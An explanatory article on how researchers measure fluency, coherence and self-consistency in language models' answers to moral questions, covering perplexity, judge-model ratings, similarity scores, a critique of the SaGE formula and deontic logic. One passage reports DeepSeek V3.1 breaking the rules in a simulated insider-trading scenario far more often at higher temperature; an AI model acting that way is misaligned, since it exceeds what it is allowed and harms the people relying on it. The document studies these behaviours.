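# Fluency and logical consistency in language models' reasoning about values

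## What fluency, coherence and consistency mean in answers about values

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting one word after another. People ask these models questions about values, such as whether euthanasia is acceptable, how a library should divide a small budget, or what to tell a dying parent. The answers depend on what is good, right or important, and often there is no agreed answer key, so researchers look at other properties of the answers. Fluency is how natural and well-formed each sentence is. Semantic coherence is how well the parts of one text fit together in topic and meaning. Self-consistency is whether a reader could accept all of a model's separate answers together. A model's answers can be highly fluent and coherent but inconsistent with one another, and a reader who sees one answer at a time will not notice.

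### Two answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model: "A dying patient asks her doctor whether her treatment is working. It isn't. Should the doctor tell her a comforting lie?" The model answers: "Yes. She has little time left, and the truth would only make her suffer. A comforting lie is the last kindness the doctor can offer her." Someone else asks: "A treatment has failed and the patient is dying. When she asks her doctor if it is working, is it right to comfort her with a falsehood?" This time the model answers: "No. She needs the truth to make her remaining decisions and say goodbye to people, and the doctor can tell it to her gently."

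The verdict is the choice or judgment in an answer, here "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. The justification is the reasons the model gives for it. The first answer appeals to kindness, and the second to what the patient still has to do. Both answers are fluent, and both are coherent because each justification supports its verdict. The answer "No. She can do nothing with the truth except suffer from it" combines the second verdict with the first justification. It is still fluent, but it is incoherent because the reason given supports "yes".

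Human raters make the same distinction between individual sentences and the whole text. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts scored machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5. One summary, about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace, averaged 4.7 for fluency but only 2.7 for coherence. It opened with the tourist who filmed the fall and continued "he lost his footing", so the tourist seemed to be the one who fell. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), which describes a tool for scoring generated text, likewise treats fluency as a quality of individual sentences and coherence as a quality of how the whole text is organised.

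Unlike fluency and coherence, self-consistency is a property of a set of texts. Any score for the first answer about the doctor, be it for grammar, organisation or depth of moral thought, stays the same whether the model answers "yes" or "no" in the other conversation, so the score cannot be used to tell which answer the model gave there. A single answer may contradict itself, which is a fault of coherence, but an answer without that fault can still conflict with the model's other answers. To check self-consistency, a researcher has to collect several answers and compare them. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from three for three answers to 45 for ten.

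In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three fairly small open models on a case similar to the doctor's. A mother with late-stage dementia keeps asking where her husband is. He died five years ago, but her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. When the prompt added that the lie violated a universal duty to tell the truth, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied that the lie could be a justifiable act of compassion. When the prompt instead described telling the truth as rigid rule-following, the same model warned that the lie might manipulate a vulnerable person. Each reply reads smoothly, and the researchers found the conflict by comparing replies.

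But this conflict is milder than the one about the doctor, because the second reply reaches no verdict and the two prompts push the model in opposite directions. Each prompt is a framing change, a rewording that keeps the facts but alters the viewpoint, emphasis or suggested attitude. The two questions about the doctor are paraphrases, which keep every morally relevant feature and add no such pressure.

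Researchers use "consistency" and "coherence" in different senses. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. In research on summaries, the word usually means factual agreement with the source document, as it still does in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026). Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, use "coherence" for values that fit together from one choice to the next, which is close to self-consistency and has little to do with well-organised prose.

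### How one model comes to give both answers

The prompt is the text that a user gives a model. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely ones.

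Suppose that after the first question about the doctor, "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" 40%, at a temperature of 1. The program applies a lower temperature T by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 69% and 31%, and at zero the program always picks the more likely word. If someone asks the identical question twice at a temperature of 1, the chance of getting one "yes" and one "no" is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Any test of rewording has to allow for this noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change when someone repeats a question without rewording it.

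The example also helps to explain why each answer is coherent. Once an answer begins with "Yes" or "No", that word is part of the text from which the model computes the next word, and the most likely continuation is a defence of that answer.

Temperature can matter a great deal. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran a simulated insider-trading scenario 300 times at each of several temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and in 53.3% at 0.6, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every setting. DeepSeek's behavior varied even at temperature zero, since perfectly repeatable runs would have given either 0% or 100%.

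Within one conversation, the earlier exchange stays in the prompt, so a model that has said "yes" about the doctor can build on that answer later. A new conversation starts without that exchange unless the product adds a memory feature, so the model can't refer to its first answer when it receives the second prompt about the doctor.

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to answer in ways they prefer, producing a fine-tuned model, the kind most people use in chat. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tests both kinds. For multiple-choice questions, it measures the probability of each answer option directly, which shows how strongly a model favours an answer, not just which one it chose.

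### The other "self-consistency"

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a popular technique with a different purpose. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many solutions to the same problem from a model and took the most common final answer. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, this vote raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Textbooks and guides such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still use "self-consistency" for this vote, while *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) records the other usage, in which a self-consistent model does not contradict itself.

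Taking a majority vote over repeated samples does not make a model's answers to different questions logically consistent. Suppose 40 samples of the first question about the doctor give 31 votes for "yes", and 40 samples of the second give 28 for "no". Voting has reduced the random noise in each answer, but the two majority answers still contradict each other. Wang and colleagues built the method for problems with a fixed set of possible answers, and it can lead to the right answer only if there is one for the samples to converge on.

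### Why researchers compare answers when there is no answer key

A researcher can check a model's arithmetic against the correct answer, but there may be no such answer to the doctor's question. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Polling them does not produce an answer key, because different ways of combining their judgments give different results, and the combined judgments may be inconsistent. Researchers have been slow to act on this. Of the 69 studies of models' moral competence that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared the models' verdicts with some reference standard, and 28 checked whether verdicts stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

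*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes the logical case for such checks. A forecaster who gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second number is lower, one of the forecasts is wrong, and an observer can know this without knowing which one, or anything about football. More generally, a researcher finds related inputs, works out how the correct outputs would have to be related, and looks for cases where the model's outputs break that relation.

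This argument only partly applies to ethics. Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists even if nobody knows it yet, as with who will win a tournament. Philosophers dispute whether the question about the doctor has a correct answer, and if it has none, it no longer follows that one of the answers must be wrong.

There is still a fairly solid case for consistency, and it doesn't require deciding what the doctor should do. The doctor has to act and cannot follow both pieces of advice. Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is hard to trust someone whose choice in one situation is no guide to their choice in a related one, however reasonable each choice looks alone. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for having a value at all. On that view, a model that approves of the lie under one wording of the question and condemns it under another has not shown that it values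 either kindness or honesty.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Consistency in this sense requires the verdict to stay the same when nothing relevant changes (invariance) and to change when something decisive does (sensitivity). Libert and colleagues include both in their account of a coherent policy, by which they mean a mapping from situations to verdicts.

Software testers have long checked programs in a similar way, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the practice to language models. In one test, the researchers swapped the place names in customers' messages to airlines and checked that a program's rating of the customer's mood stayed the same. In another, they added "You are lame" to the message and checked that the rating did not become more positive. Neither test requires knowing the correct rating for any message, only how the two ratings should relate.

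It is hard to tell whether two answers to moral questions conflict. Even paraphrases need checking. Moore and colleagues read through 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and removed three that subtly changed the meaning. In one pair, the first question was whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second was whether it was the government's "responsibility" to offer one. A person might well answer yes to the first and no to the second. Questions that only share a topic are even further apart in meaning. Someone can believe that a particular doctor may lie to a particular patient and also that hospitals should forbid such lies, though the two views look opposed.

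Sensitivity is also hard to judge because people with different values disagree about which facts are decisive. If the patient has told her doctor that she wants the truth, however bad, that should weaken the first answer, which assumed the truth was of no use to her, but not the second. Libert and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding facts that brought everyone in the story into agreement. In one scenario, an assistant at a financial firm is instructed to send customers to the online privacy policy, but a customer plainly wants a direct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the details. Its verdict was too stable in some runs, where it still insisted on giving them after the legal team had reported errors in the firm's internal documents and the customer had said that reading the policy online would be better.

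A model that answers "yes" to everything passes every test of rewording but is useless as an adviser. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of how models explain their answers to moral dilemmas, found a milder form of this problem. Some models gave almost interchangeable responses to quite different dilemmas, with a statistical measure of agreement above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These models would score well on a test that measured only invariance.

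### Consistent and wrong

When questions have an answer key, researchers can measure consistency and correctness separately. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) asked several early language models for facts, such as which network first aired a television series, wording each question in several ways. They compared the models with a simple rule that always gave the most common answer for each type of question. The rule was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, a Google model of the time, was only 61.1% consistent but about twice as accurate, at 48.1%. Accuracy doesn't show how consistent a model is either. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that two models can each score 50% without agreeing on a single answer. The same could happen with one model's answers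 to two wordings of a test.

Questions about values have no accuracy score to reveal when a model is consistent only because it follows a trivial rule. A model that approved of every comforting lie, however it was worded, would look as consistent as one that rejected them all. Something similar happened in the privacy scenario, where the firm instructed the model to hold back information. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied 85 to 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the information. Kimi received 0.80 and Claude 0.81 on Libert and colleagues' overall score, which runs from 0 to 1 and favors neither option while the dilemma is open.

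## Scoring fluency and similarity of meaning

Researchers can measure how predictable an answer's wording is, or ask another model or a person to rate the answer, but none of these scores accounts for the model's other answers. To look for disagreement between answers, researchers often measure how similar the answers are in meaning. This requires few resources and no answer key, but two answers can score as very similar and still give opposite advice.

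### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and researchers often use it as a rough measure of fluency. The model works through the text and computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Multiplying the N probabilities together, taking the Nth root and dividing 1 by the result gives the same number. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model assigns every token a probability of 1.

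Suppose a model gives the four words of "You should tell her" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, and the fourth root of that is about 0.316. The perplexity is the inverse of this root, about 3.2, which means the model was about as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. In "You should not tell her", the first two probabilities are the same. If "not" has a probability of 0.2, and "tell" and "her" then have 0.5 each, the product is again 0.01, but there are now five words, so the perplexity is only about 2.5. Both sentences have low perplexity even though they give opposite advice.

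In a longer answer, the verdict has little effect on perplexity. The model in the earlier example begins its answer about the dying patient with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. If both answers are 40 tokens long and equally predictable after the first word, their perplexities differ by about 1%. A contradiction between the answers could affect the second one's perplexity if the researcher put the first answer in front of it, but that would be a score for the pair.

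Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of fluency. It can be very low for a text that repeats a stock phrase and high for a good but unusual sentence. It also depends on the model used to calculate it.

### Ratings by a judge model

A judge model is a language model that a researcher uses to grade text. It receives the answer, instructions on what to grade and usually the question. Its grade can reflect flaws that perplexity does not measure, such as a conclusion that does not follow from the reasons given.

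Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, collected such ratings after changing the moral theory behind models' answers. The theories were utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. A language model computes each word through a stack of layers, each of which passes lists of numbers to the next. They found layers where the signals for the two theories shared a path and then split, and adjusted the numbers there to favor one theory by a chosen amount, without asking for either theory in the prompt.

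The researchers tested three small open models on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each answer began by naming one of the two theories, so they could compare the names' probabilities. In Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, utilitarianism had an average share of about 62% before any adjustment. The adjustments could raise this to about 99% or lower it to about 1%.

GPT-4o then rated 500 of the adjusted answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama averaged 4.88 for coherence and 4.98 for fluency. The lowest averages, for Yi-1.5-6B-Chat, were 4.08 and 4.50. There are no ratings of unadjusted answers for comparison, so the adjustments may have lowered quality somewhat, particularly in Yi. But Llama's averages are so close to 5 that few of its answers, under either theory, can have scored badly. Both theories can support the same action, so changing the theory doesn't always change the verdict.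 The ratings show that a judge can approve of individual answers even when the moral theory behind them varies almost completely.

A judge model can detect a change of moral theory within a single answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five moral theories. In 3,596 answers from GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the theory with the most points changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of moves from one step to the next, depending on the model. Only about one answer in six kept the same leading theory throughout.

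The same judge rated the coherence of 180 of these answers from 0 to 100. Answers that kept to one theory averaged 81.9, while those that moved frequently among several averaged 49.9. Some of this gap may come from how GPT-OSS-120B judges text, since it both identified the theories and rated the coherence. The gap is still large, and it runs opposite to the steering study, where the theory changed from one answer to another but each answer looked fine by itself.

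A low coherence rating does not necessarily mean that the reasoning is worse. Huang and colleagues also ran six OpenAI models on 100 scenarios with an answer key. The models were right 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could mix theories freely. Accuracy fell to 53.4% when they had to keep to one theory, which should have made their answers more uniform.

How an answer is organised may be statistically linked to how stable the model's verdict is. The researchers took 60 answers that kept to one theory and 60 that changed theory at every step, and tried to argue the models out of their verdicts by appealing to consequences, authority and emotion. The verdict changed in 68.3% of the first group and 88.3% of the second. A property of single answers can therefore help predict how often verdicts will change in a large group, though it cannot show whether two particular answers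 conflict.

### Ratings by people

People who rate answers one at a time sometimes disagree with a judge model. Yuan and colleagues showed people 100 outputs each from Llama and Vicuna, another of the adjusted models, and asked whether the reasons matched the theory the answer named. Raters accepted 81% of Llama's outputs and 85% of Vicuna's.

The raters judged that the reasons in the remaining 19% of Llama's outputs belonged to some other theory. Llama's average coherence rating was only 0.12 below the maximum, even though such a mismatch is a fault within a single answer and might be expected to lower the rating. If the answers that GPT-4o rated had the same share of mismatches, GPT-4o deducted at most about 0.6 of a point for each one on average.

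Huang and colleagues found a wider gap, with the model judge scoring more strictly than people. GPT-OSS-120B assessed whether each change of theory within an answer was justified, and the average score was about 0.19 out of 1. About 17% of answers had no change and automatically received 1, so the answers that did change theory must have averaged only about 0.02. But three trained annotators accepted 94.4% of a sample of the changes as logically justified. Either the judge applied a far stricter standard than the annotators, or the two were in effect assessing different things. In both cases, it would be unwise to use one in place of the other.

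Readers may also follow advice without knowing how stable it is. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, cite an early study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. As its title indicates, ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice at the time, and the advice still affected what people judged to be right.

### Comparing the meaning of two answers

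The oldest automatic comparisons count shared words. BLEU, designed for translations, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, both work this way, with some differences in how they count phrases. All four words of "you should tell her" appear in "you should not tell her", and four of the second sentence's five words appear in the first. The two proportions are 1 and 0.8, and their harmonic mean, which some versions of ROUGE use, is 0.89. "Be honest with the patient" gives much the same advice as "you should tell her" but shares no words with it, so that pair scores 0. Bonagiri (2025) warns in a master's thesis, *Towards Trustworthy AI*, that answers that contradict each other morally can score highly because they use similar language.

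Sentence embeddings are meant to get past the wording. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity.

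As a simple example, each sentence can be represented by a vector that counts the words "you", "should", "tell", "her" and "not". The sentence in favor of telling her becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the one against becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Their dot product is 4 and their lengths are 2 and about 2.24, so their cosine similarity is about 0.89. The score is high because "not" counts no more than any other word, even though it reverses the advice.

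Unlike a word count, a modern embedding model can place "be honest with the patient" close to "you should tell her", and it can represent "tell" differently after "not". How far apart it places two opposite sentences depends on its training. Bonagiri and colleagues used a model trained on natural language inference data, in which people have labelled pairs of sentences by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. That should help with negation, because many contradictory pairs share most of their words. But an embedding also represents the topic, the people involved and the tone, and cosine similarity reduces all of this to one number. A similarity of 0.7 could come from opposite verdicts on the same question or from compatible remarks on slightly different questions.

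BERTScore compares texts token by token. It gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words, finds the most similar token in the other text, and averages these best matches in each direction. In the example, "you", "should", "tell" and "her" have obvious matches, but "not" doesn't. Suppose the shared words match at 0.95, since their contexts differ slightly, and the best match for "not" is 0.4. The average is then 0.95 for the sentence without "not" and 0.84 for the sentence with it, and the combined score is again 0.89. An extra "not" would make even less difference in a 40-word answer, because 40 of the 41 words in the longer version would match almost perfectly.

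In practice, contradictory answers usually differ by more than one word, because the rest of each answer defends its verdict. One answer about the dying patient appealed to kindness, and the other to the decisions she still had to make. A similarity score may well be low for that pair. But it would also be low for two answers that both favor telling her, one because she has a right to know and the other because she needs to write a will. The score reflects both the verdict and the justification, so a low score does not show which of them changed.

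### How Semantic Graph Entropy works

Semantic Graph Entropy, or SaGE, was an early attempt to use similarity to measure moral consistency, which Bonagiri and colleagues defined as following equivalent rules in situations that mean the same thing. They started with 10,000 questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of moral exchanges between people and chatbots. The open model Vicuna-13B wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the researchers kept those that scored above 0.8 on a measure that rewards the same meaning in different words. They put the resulting 50,000 questions to 11 models.

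Vicuna then read each question and answer and wrote a "rule of thumb", a short moral principle that would explain the answer. In one example from its instructions, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle, the answer is never, and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." The rule introduces the idea of cowardice, which the answer didn't mention. The rules are better understood as Vicuna's interpretation of the tested model's answers than as principles the tested model has learned, which is how Bonagiri and colleagues describe them. If Vicuna interprets two similar answers differently, the tested model appears less consistent than it was.

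Next, an embedding model converts the rules into vectors. The researchers treat the vectors as points in a graph and connect each pair with a line weighted by their similarity, so five rules give ten lines. For each rule, the researchers add up its similarities to all the rules and divide by the total for all five, which gives the rule's share, p. The five shares add up to 1.

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is −Σ p log p, the sum of each share times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. For five rules, entropy ranges from 0, when one rule has the whole total, to log 5 (about 1.61 with natural logarithms), when each rule has a share of 0.2.

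The published score combines this with the rules' average similarity, which the paper calls λ:

λ = (sum of all similarities) / (n(n − 1))

I = λ × Σ p log p

SaGE = 1 − I / log n

Here n is the number of rules. Higher scores are supposed to mean greater consistency, so five identical rules should get the highest score, presumably 1.

### Testing the formula

Five identical rules get a score of 2.25, not 1. Every similarity is 1, and the sums in the paper include each rule's similarity to itself, so the 25 similarities add up to 25. Dividing by 5 × 4 makes λ equal to 1.25. Each rule has a share of 0.2, so Σ p log p is −log 5 and I is −1.25 × log 5, which makes the score 1 + 1.25.

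The last part of the formula lacks the minus sign in the paper's general definition of entropy. Restoring it gives 1 − 1.25, or −0.25. Leaving out the comparisons of each rule with itself gives 0. The minus sign also makes less similar rules score higher, when they should score lower.

An earlier formula from the same team behaves better. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) uses cosine distance where the later paper uses similarity. It multiplies the entropy by the average distance and subtracts the result from 1. Identical rules have a distance of 0, so they score 1. (Strictly, the shares are then 0 divided by 0, but entropy can never exceed log n, so the product shrinks to 0 as the rules become identical.) Unlike the later formula, this one does not divide by log n.

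| Formula | Five identical rules | Five rules, each pair at similarity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Published, with the minus sign restored | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minus sign restored, no rule compared with itself | 0 | 0.50 |
| Earlier paper | 1 | 0.20 |
| Earlier paper, divided by log n | 1 | 0.50 |

The scores in the published paper almost certainly do not come from the published formula. That formula gives scores above 1 whenever the similarities are positive, but every score in the paper is below 0.7. The version with the minus sign restored is also an unlikely source, because it would give lower scores to models whose answers are more alike, whereas SaGE rises with BERTScore across the 11 models, with a correlation of about 0.90. The two highest scores, 0.681 and 0.641, already appear in the earlier paper, alongside the formula that uses distance. In slides for a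 talk on the work, Bonagiri and colleagues also describe the lines of the graph as cosine distances. The researchers most likely computed something close to the earlier formula and made mistakes when they wrote out the later one. The 2025 thesis repeats the published formula unchanged.

In all these versions, the entropy adds little to the measurement of similarity. If every pair of rules is equally similar, the shares are equal and the entropy is log n, whether the similarity is 0.9 or 0.1. Only the average similarity or distance differs between the two cases. If the earlier formula is divided by log n, the score for equally similar rules is their similarity.

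Uneven similarities change this only slightly. Suppose a model follows much the same rule for four wordings of a question and an unrelated one for the fifth. Suppose also that the four similar rules have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.1 to the fifth. The ten pairwise similarities then average 0.58, and the score, although calculated using graphs and entropy, is close to that average at 0.62.

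SaGE therefore has the same trouble with negation as the embeddings it uses. If four rules recommend honesty with dying patients, a fifth recommends against it in nearly the same words, and the embedding model gives the fifth a similarity of 0.8 to the others, the score is 0.86. If five rules all recommend honesty in quite different words, with a similarity of 0.6 for every pair, the score is 0.60. These numbers are invented, but the formula allows the contradictory set to score higher.

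### What a score of 0.681 means

In SaGE's best-known result, no model scored above 0.681. Bonagiri and colleagues took this as evidence that even the leading models of 2023 were morally inconsistent. They calculated each score twice, once by comparing the answers directly and once by comparing the rules.

| Model | BERTScore, answers | SaGE, answers | SaGE, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.355 | 0.243 | 0.252 |
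| OPT-13B | 0.412 | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.564 | 0.362 | 0.452 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.499 | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 0.648 | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.660 | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4 | 0.568 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.613 | 0.681 | 0.478 |

The 0.681 comes from comparing answers, although the paper defines moral consistency in terms of rules. The top score on rules is Llama-2-13B's 0.575, which the researchers reported in their slides. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks first on answers but behind Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B on rules. The GPT models answered only a tenth of the questions because of limits on access, so their scores are not quite comparable with the others.

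It is unclear which model scored 0.681. The two papers report the same scores for the GPT models' answers on all four measures, but with the model names swapped. The earlier paper gives 0.681 for GPT-4 and 0.641 for GPT-3.5, and its text describes GPT-4 as the most consistent model. The later paper reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4. The thesis cites this as evidence that larger models are not always more consistent, an argument that depends on the later paper's labels being correct.

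The thesis also describes 0.681 as a failure to reason consistently "more than 30% of the time", which treats a similarity score as a rate. The score would fall below 1 if a model gave the same verdict in different words each time, and it could be quite high even if the model often reversed its verdict in similar words. SaGE therefore cannot be converted into a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes after the question is altered.

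In the earlier paper, Bonagiri and colleagues also applied their score to the paraphrased questions themselves. These had passed a filter for having the same meaning, and they scored 0.860. Texts that say the same thing in different words therefore can't be expected to reach 1, so 0.860 is a more useful comparison for the 0.681 than a perfect score, and makes it look less alarming. If the researchers did not divide by log n when they calculated the 0.681, the average similarity could be as high as about 0.86 for ten answers. We can't tell from the 0.681 how many of the answers disagreed.

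Bonagiri and colleagues also varied the temperature. The score fell as the temperature rose when they asked the identical question five times, but it barely changed when they used five paraphrases. They concluded that inconsistency is built into the models and that changing the sampling will not remove it. The result suggests that the question's wording mattered more than random sampling. But differently worded questions may lead to differently worded answers even when the advice is the same, and SaGE would score that as inconsistency too.

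The paper's claim that consistency and accuracy are independent rests on nine models and two tests with answer keys. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, accuracy in the OPT family rose from 31.3% to 71.2% with size while the SaGE consistency score stayed around 0.15, which supports the claim. Across all nine models in the table, however, the correlation between accuracy and SaGE is about 0.62 on HellaSwag and about 0.28 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few models, but 0.62 does not support independence.

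In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to answer with a human-written rule in mind, and its SaGE score for rules rose from 0.438 to 0.548. The size of the gain is doubtful, because the main table gives 0.478 for GPT-3.5 without such a rule and 0.438 for GPT-4. The wording alone should also raise the score somewhat. A model that sees the same rule with every version of a question is likely to echo it in its answers, so the rules Vicuna infers from them will be more alike.

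The best evidence for SaGE is a comparison with human judgment. The researchers picked 500 items that called for a moral opinion, and three annotators marked whether pairs of answers meant the same thing. The annotators agreed closely, at 0.868 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each automatic score and these judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

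| Measure | Correlation when comparing rules | Correlation when comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| SaGE | 0.592 | 0.561 |
| BERTScore | 0.527 | 0.522 |
| ROUGE | 0.476 | 0.459 |
| BLEU | 0.412 | 0.391 |

SaGE did best, and the measures based on meaning beat those based on shared words, but the margins are modest. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, is about 35% for SaGE on rules and 28% for BERTScore. The benefit of using rules was also smaller in the later paper, since the earlier one reported a correlation of 0.696 for SaGE on rules and the same 0.561 on answers.

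The annotators were also judging equivalence of meaning, which is stricter than consistency. "Tell her today" and "tell her when her family is there" differ in meaning, but a doctor can follow both if the patient's family is visiting today. "Tell her today" and "never tell her" also differ in meaning, but they contradict each other. An annotator who is asked only whether two answers are equivalent has to mark both pairs "no". Separating them requires a test for contradiction, such as a classifier trained to recognise it or a translation of the answers into formal logic.

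## Finding contradictions with logic

Translating answers into formal logic and using classifiers trained to recognise contradictions can both detect reversed advice that a similarity score would miss. However, both methods also flag conflicts between answers that a reader could accept together.

### Which moral claims conflict

Two claims are contradictory if exactly one of them has to be true. "The doctor must tell the patient the truth" and "The doctor does not have to tell her the truth" are contradictory. Two claims are contraries if they can't both be true but could both be false. "The doctor must tell her" and "The doctor must not tell her" are contraries, because both are false if the doctor is free to choose. A model that makes both claims in either pair is inconsistent.

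Two answers can differ in emphasis without contradicting each other. For example, "Honesty matters a great deal here" and "Kindness matters a great deal here" can both be true, and most people would agree with both.

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions, has operators for what is obligatory (O), permitted (P) and forbidden (F). If T means that the doctor tells the patient the truth, then O(T) means that the doctor must tell her, P(T) means that the doctor may, and F(T) means that the doctor must not. The operators are connected, since forbidding an act is the same as requiring people not to do it, and an act is permitted exactly when it is not forbidden.

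| One answer | Another answer | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| O(T): the doctor must tell her | P(not T): the doctor may keep it from her | Contradictory |
| O(T): the doctor must tell her | F(T): the doctor must not tell her | Contrary |
| P(T): the doctor may tell her | P(not T): the doctor may keep it from her | Compatible |

Permission to do something is consistent with permission not to do it. Suppose one person gets the answer from a model that it is acceptable for the doctor to tell the patient, and another gets the answer that it is acceptable not to. Each may think the model has taken a side, but together the answers only mean that the doctor may choose.

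Everyday moral phrases don't always match a single operator. "Morally justifiable" suggests a permission and "the doctor's duty" an obligation, but "morally correct" could be either.

### Why conflicting duties can be consistent

An answer about the dying patient might say that the doctor has a duty to be honest and a duty to spare the patient suffering, but cannot fulfil both. This is a moral dilemma, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that two obligations are not contradictory merely because nobody can meet both. Even O(T) and O(not T) are not strictly contradictory, because the negation of "the doctor must tell her" is "the doctor does not have to tell her". They are contraries only if nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, which the table assumes.

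The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus defended this view of dilemmas in 1980. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Greenspan (1983) illustrates her position with a doctor who has two patients equally in need and can save only one. The doctor ought to save each of them, and the problem isn't just uncertainty about which one to save. Yet the rule "save your patients" is consistent, because the doctor could obey it in a world where no two patients needed help at once. On this account, the dilemma comes from the circumstances, not from a fault in the rules.

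To derive a contradiction from a dilemma, a logician has to add further principles. For the dying patient, one such argument runs as follows:

1. The doctor ought to tell her the truth.
2. The doctor ought to spare her distress.
3. The doctor cannot do both, so sparing her distress means not telling her.
4. If an obligatory act requires something else, that is obligatory too. So the doctor ought not to tell her.
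5. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. So, given the first step, it is false that the doctor ought not to tell her.

The last two steps contradict each other. Philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas often reject the principle in step 4. Another argument assumes that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that people can always do what they ought to do. Bernard Williams rejected the first assumption, and E. J. Lemmon rejected the second.

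Anyone who builds a program to check moral answers has to choose among these principles. If the program includes all of them, it will find a contradiction in every answer that describes two incompatible duties without ranking them, including many thoughtful ones. It is safer to compare conclusions, because "on balance, tell her" conflicts with "on balance, don't tell her" whatever duties the answers mention.

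Some answers, however, reach no conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a moral theory can fail to guide action by recommending incompatible acts or by recommending none. A test for contradictions can detect only the first failure, so a model can do well on it by never taking a position.

### Classifiers for pairs of sentences

A natural language inference classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction and neutral. For example, the premise "The doctor must tell her the truth" entails "The doctor may tell her the truth", contradicts "The doctor may lie to her", and is neutral towards "Her family is visiting today".

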